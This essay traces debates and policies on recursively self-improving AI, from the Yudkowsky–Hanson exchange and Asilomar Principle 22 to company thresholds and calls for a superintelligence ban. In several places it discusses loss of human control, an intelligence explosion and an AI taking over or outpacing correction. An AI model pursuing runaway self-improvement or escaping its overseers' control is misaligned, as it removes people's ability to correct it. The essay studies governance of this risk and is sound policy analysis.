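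Yudkowsky preferred a local strategy, in which somebody builds a Friendly AI before anyone builds another kind. If AI turned out to improve slowly, he thought it should be possible to switch to a majoritarian strategy. Laws might then do some good, for instance by making researchers report how they planned to keep their AIs Friendly, or by penalising those whose AIs caused damage. This was softer than his 2001 case against regulation, but it applied only if there was no foom. He argued that it would be far worse to plan for slow improvement and be wrong than to make the opposite mistake, because a plan designed for slow AI would fail catastrophically if one AI suddenly got ahead.

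Yudkowsky was too quick to treat the local strategy as the safe one. A team trying to build the first self-improving AI might get it wrong, and he admitted during the debate that he did not yet know how to build a Friendly AI. Hanson also warned that many people would see an attempt to build an AI that takes over the world as "an act of war".

The chapter also rejects the idea of building AIs that choose not to improve beyond a fixed point. Yudkowsky thought these capped AIs would make no difference unless they could defeat the uncapped ones or stop people from building them. He compared the situation to dealing cards from a deck, where sooner or later somebody would deal out a superintelligence, good or bad. The same objection applies to any limit on self-improvement that some developers can ignore.

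The Singularity Institute took a similar view of treaties two years later. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, 2010) briefly answers Joy's call for restriction. It argues that AI could help to eradicate diseases and avert nuclear war, and would give its owners a competitive advantage. Countries would therefore be tempted to cheat on a restrictive global treaty, making it "difficult to enforce". The paper instead recommends work on Friendly AI, along with research into international cooperation and ways to avoid an arms race. It doesn't claim that enforcing a treaty would be impossible, or compare the difficulty of doing so with that of making a self-improving AI safe, which was also an unsolved problem.

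### The AAAI panel

Mainstream AI researchers were much less worried. In 2008 Eric Horvitz, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel on the long-term future of the field. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, all researchers, and neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson is among them. The participants met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had discussed the risks of recombinant DNA in 1975.

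*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), the interim report by the panel's co-chairs, describes "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and a large-scale loss of control. The group that considered these dangers suggested telling people outside the field about the "low likelihood" of such radical outcomes. The panel still wanted more research on how to understand and verify the range of things a complex system might do. Some members also wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" and a clearer account of the forms it might take, which could help estimate how likely each was.

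These recommendations don't fit together well. If the term still needed a proper definition, it was early to reassure the public, and the interim report gives no detailed reasons for the panel's confidence. It does explain why the panel felt no urgency. The biologists of 1975 met during a moratorium on some of their experiments and had to respond to sudden advances, while AI researchers openly described progress in their field as somewhat disappointing.

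About five years later, according to Selman's slides *Intelligence Explosion*, a good fraction of AI researchers had come to think that progress was speeding up dramatically, mainly because machines were finally learning to see and hear. They didn't agree on what to do about it. Selman thought the field might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones, but that it would be much harder to restrict the underlying technologies, which had many other uses. He preferred safeguards, such as provable limits on a system's behaviour or separate AI modules to monitor it.

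Horvitz's *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (2014) describes a new long-term project that grew out of the 2009 panel. Its topics included losing control of AI and what research might help people understand and address a possible intelligence explosion.

### The open letter of 2015

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom explained how an AI might improve itself into a decisive lead and why it would be hard to control. In early January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks to humanity, held a conference on AI in Puerto Rico. An open letter followed on 11 January, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). Elon Musk then gave $10 million for research to carry out the letter's aims, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots.

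The Future of Life Institute's short letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), recommends more research to make AI "robust and beneficial". It proposes no restrictions and does not mention self-improvement. This helps explain how Yudkowsky and Bostrom came to sign the same text as Yann LeCun of Facebook and all three founders of DeepMind. At least eight members of the 2009 panel also signed it, including both chairs.

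Self-improvement appears in the longer document attached to the letter, *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015). The paper quotes both the 2009 panel's scepticism about an intelligence explosion and the panel's call for research. It argues that the risk doesn't have to be high to justify a modest investment, just as people insure their homes even though a fire is unlikely.

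The document also describes an obstacle to checking an AI that repeatedly modifies itself. Suppose an AI will switch to a new version only after proving that it can trust the new version's reasoning. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a consistent formal system that is powerful enough can't prove its own consistency. The AI therefore can't give such a proof for a successor that reasons as powerfully as it does, and would have to settle for a weaker successor. The document says it is not yet clear whether anyone can overcome this problem. Yudkowsky had told Hanson that this sort of mathematics was missing.

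The document's discussion of policy consists mostly of questions. It suggests judging proposals by whether governments could enforce them and verify compliance, and by whether they would reduce risk without stifling useful technology, but it doesn't recommend any particular rule for self-improving AI. Some people still objected to the agenda, and in a later version of the paper, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) "vigorously contest" the description of it as "anti-AI".

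### Altman's proposals

In early March 2015, Sam Altman, then president of the start-up accelerator Y Combinator and later a co-founder of OpenAI, went further in his post *Machine intelligence, part 2*. He called on the US government and all others to regulate the development of superhuman machine intelligence. He wanted a new agency to do it because he thought the government had lost the trust of the technology industry. Dataconomy reported the post that week in *Y Combinator’s Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon* (2015).

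Altman wanted regulators to look for groups that were training a significant machine intelligence or getting help from one. Companies would periodically show regulators what their systems could do, without having to reveal how they worked. Governments would fund groups that followed the rules, especially those doing safety research, and start planning how people might live alongside such machines.

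Altman listed his proposal on self-improvement under development safeguards. He wrote that "beyond a certain checkpoint", which he didn't define, governments "could" require self-improving software to need "human intervention to move forward on each iteration". His other examples of possible requirements were working only on computers cut off from any network and having outsiders review parts of the code. He did not expect these safeguards to stop anything except accidental errors, because people would always be the weak link, but he thought they were worth trying.

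Altman asks for human intervention, not approval, so a person could meet the requirement by pressing a button without reading anything. He also doesn't say what counts as an iteration. If it means a single change, and a program makes 1,000 a day, as in Yudkowsky's 2001 example, reviewers working around the clock would have 86 seconds for each. If it means a whole new version, they would have more time but also thousands of changes to check at once.

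Altman also wanted rules built into the first superhuman machine. It would cause no direct or indirect harm to humanity, a rule he took from Asimov. It would detect other such machines under development but do nothing about them, and it would otherwise have no effect on the world. He admitted that nobody knew how to implement these rules. Yudkowsky's objection to capped AIs applies here too, since a machine that only detects others can't prevent the next one from being dangerous, though its warning might give people time to act.

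Altman was more optimistic about competition than the Singularity Institute had been. He doubted that American companies would lose their huge head start because of "a little bit of regulation." But that argument only supports regulating while the lead is large. If it shrank, companies would have a stronger reason to resist a rule that made them stop at every iteration.

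## Asilomar Principle 22: its wording, its signatories and its effect

Less than two years after Altman's post, many leading AI researchers agreed on a rule for self-improving AI. Principle 22 of the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), a list of 23 guidelines, requires "strict safety and control measures" for AI systems "designed to recursively self-improve or self-replicate" in a way that "could lead to rapidly increasing quality or quantity". Unlike Altman's post, it gives no examples of what those measures might be.

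### The conference and the drafting

The principles came out of a conference that the Institute held at Asilomar, where the 2009 panel had also met, from 5 to 8 January 2017. It was a sequel to the one in Puerto Rico. More than 100 people attended, according to the encyclopedia article *Asilomar Conference on Beneficial AI*. *Policy Paper on the Asilomar Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (Bartosch, Bauberger and colleagues, 2018) puts the number at almost 1,000, and *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) puts it at over 1,000. The lower figure is more believable because Gizmodo, which interviewed participants at the time, wrote of "dozens of experts". The larger numbers may come from confusing attendees with signatories.

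The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the principles were drafted. The organisers read existing reports on the opportunities and threats of AI, compiled a long list of views on how to manage the technology, and condensed it into a set of principles. They surveyed the attendees before the conference and revised the list heavily in response. At Asilomar, small groups discussed the principles, added several new ones and sometimes wrote competing versions of the same one. The organisers then surveyed all the participants on every version and kept only the principles that at least 90% of them supported.

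The Institute's account doesn't include the earlier drafts or the vote count for each principle. Principle 22 may have had rival versions, and it may have passed unanimously or only narrowly. If 100 people voted, ten could have opposed it.

It isn't clear who first put self-improvement on the list. Patrick Lin, a philosopher who attended, told Conn (2017) in *Patrick Lin Interview* that the principles were something like a "meta-analysis" of earlier proposals from Stanford, the engineering body IEEE and the White House. Both the Stanford project, Horvitz's One Hundred Year Study, and the Institute's own 2015 research document covered a possible intelligence explosion.

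### What the principle covers

Because of the words "designed to", whether the principle covers a system depends on what its builders intended. Lenat built Eurisko to revise its own heuristics, so it would qualify if anyone thought it could improve rapidly. The principle would not cover a model that a company built to write software and that turned out to be good at rewriting itself. That is a strange gap, because nobody will have prepared for a takeoff that nobody planned. Yudkowsky's 2001 advice to put a counter in every recursively self-improving system was broader in this respect.

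Joy and the Foresight Guidelines had already raised the separate danger of self-replication. If a program copies itself every hour and each copy does the same, there will be almost 17 million after a day, none better than the first. "Quantity" presumably refers to self-replication and "quality" to self-improvement.

"Could" excludes very little, and "rapidly" is undefined, so it might mean within a week or over two years. This vagueness probably helped the principle to pass, because people who shared the 2009 panel's scepticism about an intelligence explosion could support it while expecting that it would never apply.

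Taken literally, Principle 22 may be the most demanding of the 23 principles. Nineteen of them contain the word "should", only Principles 13, 21 and 22 contain "must", and Principle 9 contains neither. Principle 13 bars uses of personal data that "unreasonably" curtail people's liberty, and Principle 21 requires efforts to reduce risks in proportion to their expected impact. Principle 22 has no such qualification, so its measures have to be strict even if the expected harm is small.

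Principle 22 doesn't define recursive self-improvement or set a threshold for it. It gives no one the job of choosing the measures or checking that developers have taken them, and there is no penalty for ignoring it. "Strict safety and control measures" could mean Yudkowsky's counter, Altman's human intervention at each iteration, on-site government inspectors, or whatever a company was already doing. It is also unclear whether the measures have to be in place before anyone builds the system or only once it is running.

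Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who took part, defended the vagueness of Principle 1, which calls for "beneficial intelligence". He told Gizmodo he hoped people would interpret it in many ways, because the important thing was that developers think about the consequences of their work at all. Such vagueness is reasonable in a statement of purpose, but in a safety requirement it leaves each developer to decide what counts as strict.

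Bartosch and colleagues, writing for the Federation of German Scientists, complained that the principles use many undefined legal terms, and asked who has the right to define them. Their deeper objection was to relying on control. They expected that a strong AI would at some point improve itself in ways people could no longer follow, because people learn more slowly, and that correcting it would then be impossible. If so, control measures on a running system will eventually fail, however strict. The group therefore wanted all the necessary safeguards finished well before anyone created a strong AI.

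They compared this to nuclear strategy and climate policy, where governments already accept that they have to act before a danger becomes irreversible. They wanted safeguards that would stop a strong AI from endangering anyone "in any form, at any time, under any circumstances". No technology meets that standard, and a government that took it literally could never allow anyone to build a strong AI.

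### People and models working together

The principle is hardest to apply when a company's staff and AI models build the next model together, which is also the most relevant case now.

On a narrow reading, Principle 22 doesn't apply. The staff make the decisions, the company designed the current model to write code and run experiments, and the next model is a separate system, so no model improves itself. On a broad reading, the principle does apply, because each model helps to build a successor that is better at building models, and the company intends this. Good's original argument was about a machine that designs a better machine, so it would be odd to exclude successors.

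Human involvement slows the process, but perhaps not enough to matter. Suppose a new model takes a year to build, and the AI then learns to do 90% of the work almost instantly while staff do the remaining 10% at their old pace. The next model would take about five weeks. Most people would call that rapid, and a rule against runaway self-improvement would be of little use if it didn't cover such cases.

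The broad reading therefore fits the principle's purpose better. But the narrow one is closer to the ordinary meaning of "self-improve", and a company that preferred it would not have to defend it to anyone.

### Who signed

*FLI August, 2018 Newsletter* (Kumar, 2018) names Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Jeff Dean of Google, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Ray Kurzweil among the signatories. Research leaders at Facebook, Apple and OpenAI also endorsed the principles, as did some people from outside the field, such as the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt.

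The Future of Life Institute gives two different totals on the same page. The top of the page lists 5,720 signatures, but a passage further down lists 1,200 AI and robotics researchers and 2,342 others, which makes 3,542. The smaller total is almost certainly an old one that nobody updated. The California Legislature's *ACR-215 23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) put the number of researchers at more than 1,200 in March 2018, and Kumar reported more than 3,800 signatories in all by that September. The Legislature's later resolution, *ACR 96* (2023), lists 1,797 researchers and 3,923 others, which add up to 5,720.

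None of these numbers measures support for Principle 22, because people signed the whole list. The computer scientist Dan Weld, for example, signed although he was bothered by Principle 19, which advises against strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI. He agreed with it as a scientist, but thought it implied that superhuman AI might arrive very soon, and he considered that idea a distraction. He told the Future of Life Institute that he worried much more about job losses, and about terrorists using AI to kill people, than about an AI deciding by itself to kill people.

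Yampolskiy, who also signed, took the opposite view. He pointed out that cryptographers plan for the worst case by default, and thought people working on AI safety should likewise assume that AI will become as capable as possible, since no harm would be done if they were wrong. A self-improving AI with no obvious limit is the sort of case he had in mind. Weld, by contrast, could have signed without giving Principle 22 much thought, but the total counts both signatures equally.

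Lin's reasons for signing were even looser. He told Conn that the principles seemed to be heading in the right direction but would take work to clarify. He doubted the wording of several, including Principle 21, because he thought "commensurate" could refer to the probability of a disaster, the damage it would do, or the two multiplied together. These readings give very different answers for a catastrophe that would affect everyone but is extremely unlikely. Principle 22 avoids this problem only by requiring strict measures in every case and leaving "strict" undefined.

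### California's resolutions

The principles came closest to becoming law in California, where the legislature endorsed them in a resolution but didn't require anyone to follow them. Assemblyman Kevin Kiley's resolution, the California Legislature's *ACR 215* (2018), had 73 sponsors and passed the Assembly on 25 June 2018 and the Senate on 30 August. It reprints all 23 principles and expresses the legislature's support for them as "guiding values" for AI and AI policy. Its only instruction is for the Assembly's chief clerk to send copies to the resolution's author. Kiley said that endorsing the principles would help reinforce the state's "competitive edge" in AI, so he evidently didn't expect them to slow AI development there.

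In 2023 the Assembly voted 74 to 0 for ACR 96, a nearly identical resolution. The Senate sent it to its judiciary committee, where it died. *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023), an analysis for members by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, reports that the resolution's author acknowledged the principles are not legally binding. No organisation had registered support or opposition.

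A few weeks before this analysis, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed a statement about the risk of human extinction from AI. The committee's analyst wrote that the resolution "does not speak specifically to the existential threat", but Principle 21 mentions existential risks by name, and Principle 22 comes directly after it. If the analyst overlooked this, many of the members probably did too, so the unanimous vote is poor evidence that they wanted strict controls on self-improving AI.

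Another resolution that year, AJR 6 (California Legislature, 2023), would have urged the federal government to impose a moratorium of at least six months on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. It relied on Principle 20, under which advanced AI should be planned for and managed with care, and it failed as well. Blue and Hogan note that the Future of Life Institute had singled out the same principle in its own open letter calling for such a pause. Principle 22 would have been an awkward basis for a pause because it allows people to build self-improving AI as long as they control it, even though it was the obvious principle to cite for anyone worried about losing control.

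### Whether anyone had to follow it

Gizmodo observed in 2017 that developers could violate the principles and "face no consequences". Lin replied to this kind of criticism that norms can work without legal force. He cited the Ottawa Treaty against anti-personnel landmines, which he said the United States followed for fear of condemnation even though it had not joined. That example became weaker in November 2024, when the United States agreed to supply such mines to Ukraine. It also depends on other countries being able to see what happened, and a self-improving program inside a company is less visible than landmines.

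In *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2017) objected that the list called for transparency only about the causes of harm and about AI's part in judicial decisions. Principle 22 doesn't require a company to tell anyone that it is building a self-improving system or how it is controlling that system. Outsiders can hardly condemn a company for breaking a norm if they don't know that the company has broken it.

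The biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 had more effect on policy. Blue and Hogan recount that about 140 scientists, most of them molecular biologists, recommended physical and biological barriers to contain new organisms. A year later the US National Institutes of Health turned these recommendations into guidelines for the research it funded. It could do so because the biologists had described specific barriers for specific experiments. Principle 22 doesn't specify any measures, so an agency would have had to devise them before it could write similar guidelines.

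Blue and Hogan, however, do not regard the 1975 meeting as a model. They argue that invitation-only meetings let the people who develop a technology decide which of its risks count, and leave the public and regulators to catch up. They see the AI principles as a way for industry to strengthen its control over the rules. This view fits the drafting process, in which only invited participants could vote, but it fits less well with the Institute's 2023 request for a pause, which the industry did not want.

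### Company thresholds and the call for a prohibition

By 2025 the largest AI companies had written rules that were more precise than Principle 22. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 defined a model as capable of recursive self-improvement if it either amounted to a superhuman research scientist or produced a new generation of models in about four weeks, a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and kept up that pace for several months. OpenAI said it would then halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic's policy that year set a threshold at a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Google DeepMind's set one at a model that could do the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at about the same cost.

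These thresholds depend on what a model can do, whatever its builders designed it for, so they cover models that the words "designed to" exclude. OpenAI's also puts a number on "rapidly", and it can apply while people are still involved. Like Principle 22, the thresholds were weak because they were voluntary. Each company decided whether its own model had crossed the line, and could rewrite the rule if it had.

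Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced a simpler measure in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. The wait applies directly when staff and models build the next model together.

A fixed wait matters more as development speeds up. Waiting 14 days adds about 4% to the development time of a model that takes a year to build, but 40% if the model takes five weeks. Even if each redesign took half as long as the last, as in the invented example, a company that waited 14 days every time could complete no more than 26 a year. The wait doesn't limit how large each improvement is, though, or slow down other companies.

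The Future of Life Institute has moved from asking for controls to asking for a ban. Its 2025 Statement on Superintelligence calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be done "safely and controllably". The institute lists 134,015 signatures for the statement, more than 20 times as many as the principles have. Bengio and Russell signed both documents.

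Principle 23 of the Institute's 2017 list allowed people to build superintelligence if they did so for the benefit of all humanity. Under the 2025 statement, nobody may build it until the two conditions are met. But the statement does not cover the process of self-improvement, which Principle 22 addressed. A company could obey the prohibition while running a self-improving system that had not yet reached superintelligence, and if Good was right about the intelligence explosion, the company might have little time to stop the system before it did. A ban on superintelligence would therefore probably also need a rule on self-improvement, with the definition and threshold that Principle 22 lacks.

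In a poll published with *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* of March 2026, 69% of respondents agreed that superintelligence should be prohibited until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be developed safely and controllably, and 9% disagreed. The question was easy to agree with, since few people would want a company to build superintelligence while scientists still thought it unsafe. The poll didn't measure what respondents would give up to prevent that.
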